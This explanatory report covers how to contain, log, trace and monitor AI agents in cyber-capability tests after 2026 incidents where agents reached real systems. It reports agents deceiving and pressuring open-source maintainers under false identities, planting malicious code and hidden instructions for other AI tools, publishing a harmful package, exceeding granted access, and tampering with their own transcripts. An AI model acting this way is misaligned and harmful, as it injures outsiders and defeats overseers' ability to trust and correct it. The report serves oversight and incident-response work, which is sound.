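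Other useful stop conditions are an attempt to open an account, a message to a real person, and a complaint from outside. Anthropic's classifier, a program that sorts actions into permitted and suspect ones, blocks a suspect action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. The American agencies recommend criteria for recognising and scoring near-misses, cases in which nothing got out but easily could have. This seems sensible, because a connection blocked in one run is a warning about later runs.

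### Who does what

Anthropic supplied the model, Irregular supplied the environment, and each had reason to think the setup was sound. Irregular now plans a clearer process for working with its customers to record each challenge's setup, assumptions and settings. A single shared page could hold much of this information. If there had been a page with the line "internet access: none" and spaces for the tester's name and the time of the test, someone would have had to run the test or leave the spaces empty.

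The evaluator is better placed to build the environment, check the names and watch the runs. The developer knows which safeguards it has removed and what the model has done in earlier tests, so it should approve the scope. It should also run the connection check itself, since that takes little time and doesn't rely on the evaluator's assumptions. Either side should be able to stop a run without the other's permission.

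The page should also name one person to investigate if something goes wrong and another to contact the people affected, with a deputy for each. The investigator needs access to both companies' records. Irregular wants the terms for sharing transcripts settled in advance, because a transcript may contain a developer's secrets and a victim's passwords, and lawyers will take days to agree on terms if they first discuss them during an incident. If nobody is assigned to contact the victim, the developer may assume that the evaluator has already written, while the evaluator waits for the developer to approve the letter.

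In August OpenAI promised to review its approach to outside testing, covering how it agrees on scope, judges requests for internet access, sets expectations for isolation, credentials and stop conditions, and handles notification. By early December 2026 it does not seem to have published any document presented as the outcome, though it has published related material. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's September principles give outside assessors four areas to examine, including how agents interact with access controls and sandboxing, and give developers time to fix problems before publication. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* set out protocols for assessors from four organisations, including rules on scoping and on a secure on-site environment. Assessors working on OpenAI's premises face a different problem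 from a firm that builds its own cyber range elsewhere.

Irregular's promised white paper on best practice doesn't seem to be public yet either, so evaluators who want detailed rules have Anthropic's list and the American guidance. Anthropic's list has more force in practice, because Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to it, and resumed outside cyber evaluations only with those practices in place.

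### How much internet a test needs

AISI and Irregular both defend giving models internet access in tests because it is more realistic, since a model without it may look weaker than it would be in a criminal's hands. Underestimating a model is a serious failure if the test is meant to warn a developer before release.

Willison (2026) was surprised that AISI ran these agents without any network sandboxing, but not at all surprised that they then attacked real targets. AISI largely concedes the point. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved, although it already used finer network controls in its other evaluations. AISI now requires an active justification for internet access. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, AISI reports that it has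 tightened its controls and can resume most evaluations.

Breaking "internet access" into parts resolves much of the disagreement. AISI's agents needed to download tools but not to open accounts, publish anything or write to strangers, and AISI told OpenAI that its model's unsanctioned actions were not required to complete the task. An evaluator can copy the necessary tools and documentation onto a server inside the range and keep the outside connection closed. The agent then has most of what a human attacker would download, though it can't search for anything the evaluator did not anticipate.

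When a copy isn't enough, the American agencies recommend a strict allowlist of permitted destinations, with all traffic passing through a monitored gateway. A permitted destination may still let the agent do more than the test requires. An agent can get tools from GitHub, but it can also contact people there, and in the Kimi K3 test the answers were there too. The gateway should therefore also restrict what the agent can do at each destination, for example by allowing only downloads from a few named projects. Some risk remains, because an agent can do harm just by reading, as when it copies an exposed database.

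Some tests will still need more freedom than that. Anthropic sets a good condition for testing its unreleased models. It will work with the evaluator to determine whether the evaluator can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its declared scope. If not, the need for realism doesn't justify the extra freedom, because the evaluator would be relying on the agent's restraint, which is one of the things the test is supposed to measure.

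### Letting strangers see where the traffic came from

If some traffic does go outside the test, its recipients should be able to find out who sent it. Researchers who scan the internet worked out conventions for this years ago. In 2013 Zakir Durumeric, Eric Wustrow and Alex Halderman released ZMap, a program that can contact nearly every public IPv4 address from one computer in under 45 minutes. Such a scan looks to a server's owner much like the first step of an attack.

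Their paper therefore advised researchers to warn their own network administrators, scan no more than they need to, and spread the traffic out. It also said that the scanning computers' addresses should lead to a web page explaining the study, and that researchers should promptly exclude anyone who asks. In about 200 scans of the whole internet, the team heard from 145 recipients, fewer than one per scan. It excluded the networks of 91 organisations and individuals, which together held about 0.11% of public addresses, so the exclusions barely limited the research.

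The conventions are voluntary, and they have had to cover many kinds of users. *Ten Years of ZMap*, which Durumeric and colleagues published in 2024, describes hundreds of research papers that used the tool and a security industry that has built products on it. Marks can also be easy to remove. For years, ZMap's packets carried the number 54321 in a field that network operators could check, but because the program is open source, anyone who wanted to hide could change the number.

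An agent evaluator can adopt most of this. It sends all outside traffic from a few addresses that it uses for nothing else, and puts up a page with its name, the dates of the test, a way to opt out and a telephone number. The American agencies likewise recommend a channel through which outsiders can report incidents. Someone has to be available to answer reports for as long as the agents are active. A timeline from AISI's technical report, which Willison reproduces, covers about 34 hours of one agent's activity, so staffing only office hours would leave much of that time uncovered. The evaluator adds opt-outs to a list that the gateway enforces, so they apply whether or not the agent has read them.

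A scan sends a few harmless packets to each address, so its operators can truthfully describe it as benign on their page. But an agent may do something nobody planned, so its testers should use their page to ask recipients to block and report anything suspicious, and to make clear that the mark gives the agent no permission to enter recipients' systems.

An address shows which network the traffic came from, but many customers of a cloud company may use the same address over time. Signed requests are more precise. In 2025 the IETF set up a working group called Web Bot Auth, whose approach builds on an existing standard for signing web messages. It works roughly as follows:

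1. The operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private one and publishes the other on its own website.
2. For each request, the operator's software signs a few details, such as the destination and an expiry time, and attaches the signature with a pointer to the public key.
3. The receiving site fetches the public key and checks the signature. If it matches, the request came from someone who holds the private key.

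In an evaluation, the gateway should sign the agent's requests, because the agent could copy a private key kept inside the sandbox and use it elsewhere. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the gateway has to decrypt each request, sign it and encrypt it again, which also lets the evaluator inspect what the agent sends.

A signature identifies the operator but not the agent. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and co-authors proposed giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier and making information about the instance available to those who deal with it. This is meant to help, for example, an investigator who doesn't know whom to investigate, or a person who needs to get a malfunctioning system shut down. They thought identifiers were most warranted where a system can have a large effect, for instance by moving money or contacting people.

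For an evaluation, the natural choice is to treat each run as an instance. The gateway can add a random code to every request, and the evaluator can keep a private table that links each code to a run and a model. If an outsider reports a code, the evaluator can immediately look up the run and model behind it. The code should reveal nothing about either, since developers don't want to disclose unreleased models in other companies' server logs.

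### Where the marks fail

If the gateway adds the marks after a request has left the sandbox, the agent doesn't see them, so marking should do little to make a test less realistic. The agent may notice that some websites refuse its requests, because many sites block automated visitors. Those blocks would affect a test of whether an agent can get past them, but an evaluator can build websites with such blocks inside the range. In most cyber tests, the outside sites only supply tools, so the test still works if their owners know about it.

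Marks on network traffic often don't reach the person affected by an agent's actions. When an agent acts through an online service, the service receives the marked requests but passes on only their content.

| What the agent does | Who receives the marked traffic | What the affected person sees |
|---|---|---|
| Visits a company's website | The company | The marked request, in the server log |
| Uploads a package | The package registry | The package and its listed author |
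| Proposes a code change | The code-hosting site | An account name and profile |
| Sends an email from a webmail account | The webmail company | A sender's address and the text |
| Connects through Tor, an anonymity network | The first computer in the Tor network | An unrelated address |

AISI's case involved several of these rows, including the last. Even if AISI had marked every request, the maintainer would have seen only a stranger's GitHub profile. If a test needs accounts, the evaluator should open them beforehand, name itself in the profile and prevent the agent from editing it. The gateway should block sign-up pages, Tor and similar relay services. Marking can't replace a closed boundary, because an agent may still find an account that someone else has left open, as OpenAI's model did with another agent's token.

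Marks can also be forged. Anyone can copy a contact page or put "AISI safety test" in the text of a request, and an attacker might do so in the hope that an administrator will ignore the traffic. An IP address is harder to fake when the sender needs a reply, and a signature is harder still unless the private key leaks. But most owners of small websites will never check a signature, so they need someone to ask. If they can send the evaluator the time, address and code from their logs, the evaluator can compare them with its own records and tell them whether the traffic came from its test. Until they get an answer, they should treat the traffic as an attack.

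## Keeping records from which the agent's actions can be reconstructed

When an outsider reports a time, an address and a run code, the evaluator can answer only from records it made while the agent was working. Running the agent again won't recover what those records lack. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined what OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, leaves on a computer's disk. They kept everything they could constant, but the same request still left different traces. When they asked for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited its file of standing tasks.

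### What each layer shows

An evaluator needs several kinds of record because each has gaps.

| Layer | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The model's written reasoning, its tool calls and the results it received | Anything a tool did without reporting it; often the full reasoning |
| Tool-call log | The commands the tools ran, their times and any errors | The reason for a command; its effects on distant machines |
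| Egress and name-lookup logs | The addresses the sandbox contacted, the names it looked up, the times and the amount of data | Usually the content; what the recipient did next |
| List of credentials and accounts | The keys and accounts available in each run, and where they came from | Any that the agent obtained without anyone noticing |
| Snapshots before and after | The files and settings that changed inside the test | Changes the agent reversed; everything outside |

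For the harmful package that Anthropic's model uploaded to PyPI, the transcript would contain the upload command and the reply, and the tool-call log would confirm when the command ran. The egress log would show a connection to PyPI and roughly how much data went out. The list of accounts would show whether the evaluator had supplied the account that published the package. Comparing snapshots would probably reveal the package's files in the sandbox. None of these layers would record installations of the package on other systems.

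Gruber and Hilgert found that the transcript was the richest single source. In OpenClaw, each tool call has an identifier that its result repeats, so an investigator can match the two. But the providers of several leading models return only a summary of the model's reasoning. OpenClaw also doesn't permanently store the exact text given to the model at each step, and in long sessions it replaces older text with a summary. An investigator may therefore know that the agent once received an instruction but not whether the model could still see it. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for investigating systems of several agents, treats an agent's account of its own motives as something that needs explaining, rather than as evidence of a cause. Anthropic learned this in July, when it relied too heavily on its models' reasoning.

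The tool-call log should come from the software that runs the tools, so that it is separate from the transcript. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a record that another reader could replay. For each call, it includes the command or request, the files or web addresses involved, the time if available, and a pointer to the raw log. It also includes a hash of each file the agent produces, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if the contents change.

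Name-lookup logs list the names that the sandbox looked up to get numeric addresses. The names help identify the website, because one address at a cloud company can serve thousands of them. The logs can also reveal an attempt that the gateway then blocked. Neither these logs nor the egress log normally show what the agent sent, unless the gateway decrypts the traffic.

The list of credentials starts with the keys the evaluator issued for the run, but someone has to add any the agent finds or creates. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers record whether an agent got into each tool with no credentials, with the user's or developer's credentials, or through an account it opened itself. At AISI, later agents used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. Such a list would have helped distinguish the agent that opened an account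 from those that used it.

### What a comparison of snapshots can find

Gruber and Hilgert installed OpenClaw on a virtual machine, saved a copy of its disk, performed one action and saved another copy. A program then listed every file or folder that had appeared, disappeared, or changed its name, content or timestamps. The researchers filtered out changes the operating system makes on its own and inspected the rest.

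An evaluator can record the files and their hashes before and after a run, then compare the two snapshots. If the first contains 40,000 files and the second 40,003, the comparison might show five new files, two missing ones and one altered settings file. This can reveal side effects the agent never mentioned, such as a security setting it switched off to get a tool working.

Comparing two snapshots can miss what the agent did to outside systems and people, because neither snapshot includes them. If the agent opened an account on a code-hosting site and wrote to a maintainer there, the snapshots might differ only by a saved login. Finding no suspicious changes therefore doesn't show that the agent did nothing outside. The comparison also misses anything the agent created and deleted between the snapshots, so a long run needs intermediate ones.

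The evaluator can extend the comparison a little by exporting the state of its own accounts at outside services. Ezell and colleagues ask for a tool's state before, during and after the agent uses it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. For an email account, the evaluator could compare the sent messages and forwarding rules. It can't do this for a stranger's server, because only the owner has the earlier state.

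### The circumstances of the run

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of incidents into three groups. System factors include training and the software around the model. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information the agent receives. They call the third group cognitive errors, which covers failures such as overlooking a warning, though they don't assume that agents think as people do.

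To tell apart the possible causes of an agent's mistake, investigators need activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools. The logs should cover every component's inputs and outputs, including those of filters and other programs that pass text to and from the model. They might show, for example, that a filter cut an error message out of a tool's result, which would make the model's mistake much easier to explain. The documentation should give the exact model version and its settings, with a log of what changed between versions. Serious cases may require access to the model itself in its original environment.

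The paper applies this to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public notices described what could happen. But without the email's text, the intermediate prompts and the reasoning, outsiders couldn't tell whether the model had failed to recognise the instructions as hostile or had recognised them and complied anyway, and these two failures would need different fixes.

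In an evaluation, the record of circumstances should also include the prompt, the scope, the gateway's settings and the result of the connection check. The evaluator should save these separately for each run. If Irregular and Anthropic had saved the result of such a check with every run, they could have found out in minutes which runs had an open connection.

### Why one layer must be out of the agent's reach

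An agent often has full control of its sandbox, because its task may be to attack machines. This lets it change any log the sandbox keeps. After the Hugging Face incident, staff of Redwood Research and the non-profit evaluator METR investigated the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the evaluated transcripts. An investigator who has only transcripts can't reliably tell which ones to trust.

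At least one layer of records should come from a machine that the agent can't log in to, change or switch off. The gateway is the natural choice because all outside traffic passes through it. The *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response*, published in 2006 by the US standards agency NIST, recommends that systems forward copies of their logs to secure central servers. The sandbox should be able to add entries there but not read, edit or delete them. It must forward its logs continuously, because a copy made at the end of the run may already contain the agent's changes.

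Comparing independent layers of records can then reveal gaps in each. Gruber and Hilgert suggest treating a tool call that appears in OpenClaw's logs but not in its transcript as a possible sign of tampering. A crash or a wrong clock could cause the same mismatch, so it justifies investigation but does not prove tampering. However, OpenClaw deletes those logs after 24 hours. At AISI, up to three days passed before anyone noticed the agents' behaviour, and by then a log kept for only 24 hours would have lost its earliest entries.

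A separate gateway's log will not record anything an agent does through a route that avoids the gateway. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents got past the isolation through shared infrastructure, so an evaluator also needs logs from the shared services around the sandbox.

### How a hash chain exposes later changes

Moving a log elsewhere protects it from the agent, but not from the people who run the log server. They may have a commercial reason to make an incident look smaller. A hash chain lets others detect later changes. Each entry gets a hash calculated from the previous hash, the entry and its time:

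`h_i = H(h_{i-1}, entry_i, time_i)`

Here `H` is the hash function. Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry with the same hash. The example below uses a much weaker function that readers can check by hand. It multiplies the previous hash by seven, adds the number of bytes sent and the minute, and keeps the last three digits. For the first entry, the previous hash is 0.

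| Entry | Minute | Bytes sent | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 120 | 0 + 120 + 1 = 121 | 121 |
| 2 | 3 | 900 | 847 + 900 + 3 = 1,750 | 750 |
| 3 | 4 | 40 | 5,250 + 40 + 4 = 5,294 | 294 |

If someone later changes the second entry from 900 bytes to 90, its hash should become 940, which doesn't match the stored 750. If they replace the 750 as well, the third hash should be 624, which doesn't match the stored 294. They could recalculate the third hash too and produce a consistent but false log, so the evaluator should regularly send the latest hash to somebody else. Anyone who received 294 when the third entry was new can prove that the log has changed.

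*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a prototype that starts the chain with a fixed word instead of 0. Its checking program recalculates the whole chain and reports the position of the first mismatch.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, measured how much each protection adds. They tampered with ten positions in a computer-generated log of 10,000 agent actions. A hash chain alone exposed every reordering of entries but only 90% of edits and deletions, because in their version each entry stores the hash of the one before it, which leaves the final entry uncovered. They closed this gap by combining the hashes of each batch of 100 entries into a single hash. The chain also detected no forks, in which the operator shows different readers two versions of the log that are each internally consistent. The system caught every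 fork once it also published the combined hashes on a blockchain, a public record that no single party controls.

Publishing hashes for 100,000 actions this way would cost an estimated $2.30. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that the method makes most sense for organisations that haven't agreed on a neutral party in advance. A developer and its evaluator already have a contract, so they can send each other the latest hash every minute or use a timestamping service. The interval matters because an intruder who takes over the recorder can still rewrite whatever it has logged since the last hash went out.

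Keeping these records takes little computation. The full system took a median of about 48 microseconds per action and stored 512 bytes. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports roughly 44,600 entries a second on one processor core for a similar tool, while an agent's individual steps usually take tens of milliseconds or more.

A hash chain can't correct an entry that was false when someone wrote it, or reveal an action that never reached the recorder. If Irregular had put "internet access: none" into such a chain, the chain would have preserved the mistake. For the same reason, Bindschaedler and colleagues don't trust entries from a machine after an intruder has taken it over, even if every hash matches. An evaluator still has to compare the chained log with another source, such as the gateway.

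### Following one request through the records

Five layers are hard to use together unless they share identifiers. In a busy evaluation, hundreds of agents may contact the same package server within a minute, so a timestamp alone isn't enough to match an egress entry to a run.

Large websites solved a similar problem with tracing. Trace Context, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), defines a header that programs attach to web requests. The header contains a random 32-character identifier for the whole chain of work and a shorter one for the current step. Each program passes on the long identifier and adds its own step. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, provides common formats and software for recording these steps, which it calls spans. An evaluator could attach the same long identifier to the prompt, the tool call and the gateway entry, and add it to its private table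 of run codes. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that hash-chained records can be sent as spans, so an evaluator that already uses tracing needn't build a second system.

When an agent's logs refer to records by label, the table linking those labels to the records is part of the evidence. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of including such a table, using 64 saved actions by agents in a simulated bank. In one case, an agent read a bill, paid the account named on it and cited its source as "in-3". Two AI models were given the logs and asked which record the agent had cited. In 28 cases, the logs were not enough to answer without the table. Adding it reduced the number of unsupported answers in these cases from 26 to four for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 21 to five for GPT-5.6 Luna.

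In 22 of the 26 cases, Sonnet's unsupported answer was correct. An evaluator that only checked answers against the full record would have thought Sonnet was doing well, although Sonnet was guessing. A simple program that matched labels exactly made no errors in the 64 cases. Evaluators should therefore export the table along with the logs, and use ordinary software for matching wherever they can. The study covers one simulated setting, so the error rates may not apply elsewhere.

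Named fields also make it easier for reviewers to search records for outside effects. In one of Bindschaedler and colleagues' test scenarios, a text search for safety checks returned 79 matches, but only one was relevant. A search of the appropriate field returned only that match.

Trace identifiers usually stop being useful when a request reaches another organisation. The receiving site may ignore the header that carries the identifier or never log it. Trace Context also lets a site replace an incoming identifier with a new one, which is sensible when the site doesn't know the sender. Even if the site keeps the identifier, it records the later steps in its own private logs. Bindschaedler and colleagues observe that common tracing tools are built for a single party that both produces and uses the data. They propose that each organisation's log refer to the matching entry in the other's, but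 this requires the organisations to cooperate beforehand, and the owner of a website that an agent reaches by accident won't have agreed to do so.

The gateway should also record the exact time, the source address, the destination and the page or service requested. An ordinary server would log these details, so a site owner who has never heard of tracing can still supply them.

### Collecting evidence before it disappears

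Once someone suspects that an agent has acted outside its test environment, the order in which evidence is collected matters. Brezinski and Killalea (2002), in *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, advise investigators to start with whatever will vanish soonest. Their example order is the processor's own temporary storage, memory and the list of running programs, temporary files, the disk, logs on other machines, the network layout and finally archived copies. They also advise collecting evidence before analysing it and leaving the machine running until collection is complete.

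Evaluation systems often delete each sandbox as soon as its run ends. When a stop condition is met, the system should freeze the sandbox instead. If the sandbox is a virtual machine, the host computer can pause it and save its memory from outside. This stops the agent immediately and doesn't rely on programs inside the sandbox, which the agent may have changed. It also avoids a danger that Brezinski and Killalea describe, in which a program detects that it has lost its network connection and wipes the evidence.

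An evaluator could then work in this order:

1. Pause the sandbox and save its memory.
2. Copy the temporary files and then the whole disk.
3. Suspend automatic deletion of logs at the gateway, the shared services and the model provider.
4. Save any public trace of the agent, such as a package page or a posted message, without using access that the agent obtained.
5. Save the prompt, settings and software versions.

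If possible, different people should do the first and fourth steps at the same time, because the shortest-lived evidence may be on somebody else's website. PyPI, for example, removed the harmful package after about an hour. NIST's guide ranks sources by their likely value, how quickly they disappear, and how much effort they take to obtain. Getting an internet provider's records, for instance, typically requires a court order, according to the guide.

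Before the run, the evaluator should synchronise all machines with the same time source and set them to log in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). If the gateway's clock is 90 seconds fast, a connection can appear to follow the wrong command or belong to another agent. Brezinski and Killalea also want investigators to record how far each clock has drifted, since correcting a clock without recording the drift would leave older entries wrong. METR had to work with reconstructed timestamps that could contain small errors. Such errors may not matter for a chart of hourly activity, but they could put two actions a second apart in the wrong order.

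Investigators also keep a chain of custody, a record of who found each piece of evidence, who held or handled it, how they stored it and when it changed hands. They copy the evidence, confirm that the hashes of the original and the copy match, and then examine only the copy. When Irregular sends a transcript to Anthropic, for example, both can note its hash, so that neither can later claim to have had a different version.

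NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) allows organisations to skip formal custody procedures for minor incidents, because most malware infections never lead to a prosecution. It still treats the data as evidence and recommends that responders protect its integrity, record its origin and document their own actions. A record of responders' actions is particularly useful in agent evaluations, where an investigator's test connection could look like another step by the agent. Formal custody procedures are worthwhile whenever a run may have reached an outsider, who might go to the police or to court.

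### How long to keep the records

Anthropic found its January 2026 incident in August, about seven months later. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Under a 30-day limit, the January transcripts would have been deleted months before Anthropic found the incident. Ezell and colleagues support a limited default period, with longer storage for activities where incidents are more likely or more severe. Tests in which agents attack machines qualify for longer storage.

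Seven months is probably an underestimate of how long such incidents can stay hidden, because nobody can find an incident in transcripts that no longer exist. A reasonable rule would look like this:

| Record | Keep it for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts, logs, credential lists and settings | Two years after the run | More than three times the longest known delay |
| Lists of files and hashes from the snapshots | Two years after the run | Small, and enough to show which files changed |
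| Full copies of disks and memory | 90 days | Very large, and limited to the inside of the test |
| All records of a run that may have reached an outsider | Until the investigation, repairs and any legal claims end | The affected party may need them |

Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs. If each transcript were 10 megabytes, storing them all would take about 1,400 gigabytes and cost roughly $28 a month at two cents per gigabyte. Hash-chained records of a thousand actions per run would add only 72 gigabytes. But two uncompressed 10-gigabyte disk copies per run would take 2.8 million gigabytes and cost about $56,000 a month. These sizes and prices are assumptions, but they suggest that cost justifies limiting disk copies but not deleting transcripts early.

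The law may require organisations to keep logs for longer. Robinson (2026), who runs the legal technology publication ComplexDiscovery, points out that in US federal cases an organisation may have to preserve relevant agent logs once it can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can act if data was lost because the organisation didn't take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the data can't be recovered or replaced. The court can impose the most serious penalties only if the organisation intended to deprive the other side of the evidence.

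Contracts should name the party that keeps each record. Ezell and colleagues note that some developers offer approved customers an arrangement in which the developer stores no data by default. If an evaluator tests a model under such an arrangement, the evaluator's copy of the records may be the only one. NIST's 2025 guidance recommends planning for what happens after a supplier relationship ends. For an evaluator, that means the two-year retention period should continue even if the developer hires another firm.

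The strongest argument for shorter storage is privacy. When an agent copies passwords or customer records from a real database, the transcript contains another copy of the stolen data. If the evaluator deleted the transcript immediately, they could not tell the owner exactly what the agent took. But keeping it in the ordinary archive would expose the data to every researcher who reads transcripts and to anyone who later breaks into the archive.

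A reviewer who finds such data should move the original into an encrypted store that only a few named investigators can open, and mark the gap in the working copy. The evaluator can delete the original once the owner has what it needs and no investigation or legal claim requires the data. Bindschaedler and colleagues' design makes this compatible with a hash chain, because the chain contains only a hash of each action's content and the encrypted content is stored elsewhere. An operator can give an auditor the keys to three actions out of a thousand, or erase the content of one, without breaking the chain. Erasing content by destroying its key may or may not satisfy European data protection law, depending on the circumstances, so it is safer to delete the encrypted file and its backups as well.

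## Noticing that a run has reached the outside world

An evaluator with complete records still has to identify which of several thousand runs need a closer look. An alarm can go off while the agent is working, a reviewer can come across the run later in the stored transcripts, or an outsider can notice the effect first, and all three happened in 2026.

| Way of noticing | What it caught | Delay |
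|---|---|---|
| Live monitoring | One of AISI's runs | Up to three days |
| Retrospective review | Nine more of AISI's runs; seven of Anthropic's | Days at AISI; up to seven months at Anthropic |
| Outsiders | The Hugging Face intrusion; the malicious code in AISI's case; the harmful package on PyPI | A week at most; less than 35 hours; less than an hour |

Outsiders who noticed an attack were fast, but they didn't know that a test had caused it. The package's removal from PyPI didn't alert Anthropic, which learned about it only by searching its own transcripts in July. The owner of a poorly secured site is unlikely to notice an attack at all, and Irregular says the real domain that models attacked in its scenario lacked several common security practices.

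### The alert at AISI

AISI's exercise compared a new cyber range with one it already used. Seven models attempted the two ranges in 122 runs, of which 43 used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, data leaving one of the test machines through Tor triggered an alert to AISI's security team. The alert came from general monitoring of AISI's systems, since nobody had built a monitor for the evaluation.

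The team running the evaluation began reading the agent's activity within minutes and soon found it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub. AISI declared a security incident, stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to its most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the machines.

Over the following hours and days, reviewers went through all 122 runs with automated scans and expert reading. They found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The other five models took none in their 44 combined runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long line of activity by a single agent, and some later agents built on what it had left behind.

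In the most serious sequence, the agent tried to get harmful code into the open-source project and used false identities to deceive and pressure its maintainers. It also sent deceptive messages and files to real people, and left hidden instructions for other people's AI coding tools. Some of this activity broke GitHub's terms of service. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered the sequence its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being told to. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

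AISI's one-hour response time is good, but it doesn't include detection, which took much longer and depended on the agent using Tor, a conspicuous route. Much of the activity went through GitHub and an online file-transfer service, which the test's open internet access allowed, so general network monitoring might not have flagged anything if the agent had never used Tor. AISI describes only one alert, so reviewers seem to have found the other nine runs only because they read everything after finding the first.

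A member of the public also noticed the problem. A diagram from AISI's technical report, which Willison reproduces, shows that this person warned on the project's page that the proposed change contained malware, and that the agent publicly denied it. The warning came during the roughly 34 hours of the agent's activity that the diagram covers. Nobody at AISI had a reason to be reading that page. An evaluator that lets agents post in public could have a program forward every reply to a human, who would then see warnings like this one with very little extra effort.

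Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, concluded that detection after the fact will not be enough, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026). AISI agreed and promised monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen, which it had in place by 1 October. It also promised to audit past evaluations for similar unnoticed behaviour.

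### Anthropic's first review and the transcripts it missed

Anthropic began searching without an alert to follow on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. That day it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and it stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents.

The review covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have obtained internet access. The three incidents involved six runs, because Claude attacked the same company in four runs of one scenario. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular could both have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that watching the logs live would have helped them find the problem sooner.

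Anthropic got through 141,006 runs in two days by using an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look instead of a fixed program going through every file. This was very fast, but it missed a set of transcripts from tests that had also had internet access. Staff came across the set in August while assembling material for METR's independent investigation. Anthropic then scanned it and found a fourth incident, which happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

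So the January transcript was missed because the search had never included it, not because someone had read it and misjudged it. Preventing this would have taken a complete list of runs rather than a more accurate detector. An evaluator can get such a list from the system that starts the runs, or from the bill for computing time, and compare it with the number of transcripts under review. If the scheduler started 150,000 runs and the review covers 141,000, someone has to account for the other 9,000 before anyone publishes a total.

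Ordinary software could also have caught a warning sign in the January run. The agent accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that it could no longer solve the task and tried to abort. The abort command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test software, and the agent tried to give up seven more times. It then ended up on other people's machines. Repeated attempts to quit are easy to detect without deciding whether any particular attack was legitimate, and the evaluator would want to end such a run anyway.

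### The second review

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. The search covered everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. It also covered training environments, where models practise tasks, and the logs of subagents, which an agent starts to do part of its work.

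The review had two stages because 481 million transcripts were too many to study closely. The first was a search for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, which flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity.

This result makes it unlikely that those transcripts clearly show another incident as serious as the first four. But it applies only to incidents of "similar or worse severity", so there may have been milder effects, such as an unwanted email or an account opened on somebody's website. The first stage depends on what the tools printed, so it could miss a run in which a tool contacted an outside service and returned only a short confirmation. The second stage did not cover the other 472 million transcripts. Neither stage could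 search transcripts that had been deleted or were held by an outside evaluator such as AISI.

Finding all four known incidents again is only weak evidence that the second search catches nearly all incidents. A review that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time, so on this evidence alone the true catch rate could be as low as about half. It may be even lower, because Anthropic knew about the four incidents when it designed the second search.

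A better test is to plant invented transcripts with a range of outside effects in the archive, and hide their locations from whoever designs the search. If the search finds all of 59 planted cases, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of similar cases. If it finds all of 299, the evaluator can be equally confident that it catches at least 99%. These figures don't cover kinds of effects that the author of the planted cases didn't think of.

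### Why a very good monitor mostly raises false alarms

Suppose a monitor catches 99% of the runs that reach outsiders and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In Anthropic's first review, it would catch about six real cases and raise 1,410 false alarms from the other 141,000 runs. About one alarm in 240 would be real. Checking every alarm, at ten minutes each, would take one person 236 hours, or nearly six working weeks.

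The same monitor would have done very well at AISI, where outside actions were common:

| | Anthropic's first review | AISI's exercise |
|---|---:|---:|
| Runs | 141,006 | 122 |
| Runs known to have strayed | 6 | 10 |
| Real alarms | 6 | 10 |
| False alarms | 1,410 | 1 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.4% | 90% |

An evaluator can therefore learn little about a monitor's usefulness from its error rates without knowing roughly how often agents stray. If they stray at Anthropic's rate, the monitor can wrongly flag only one run in 23,500 for half of its alarms to be real.

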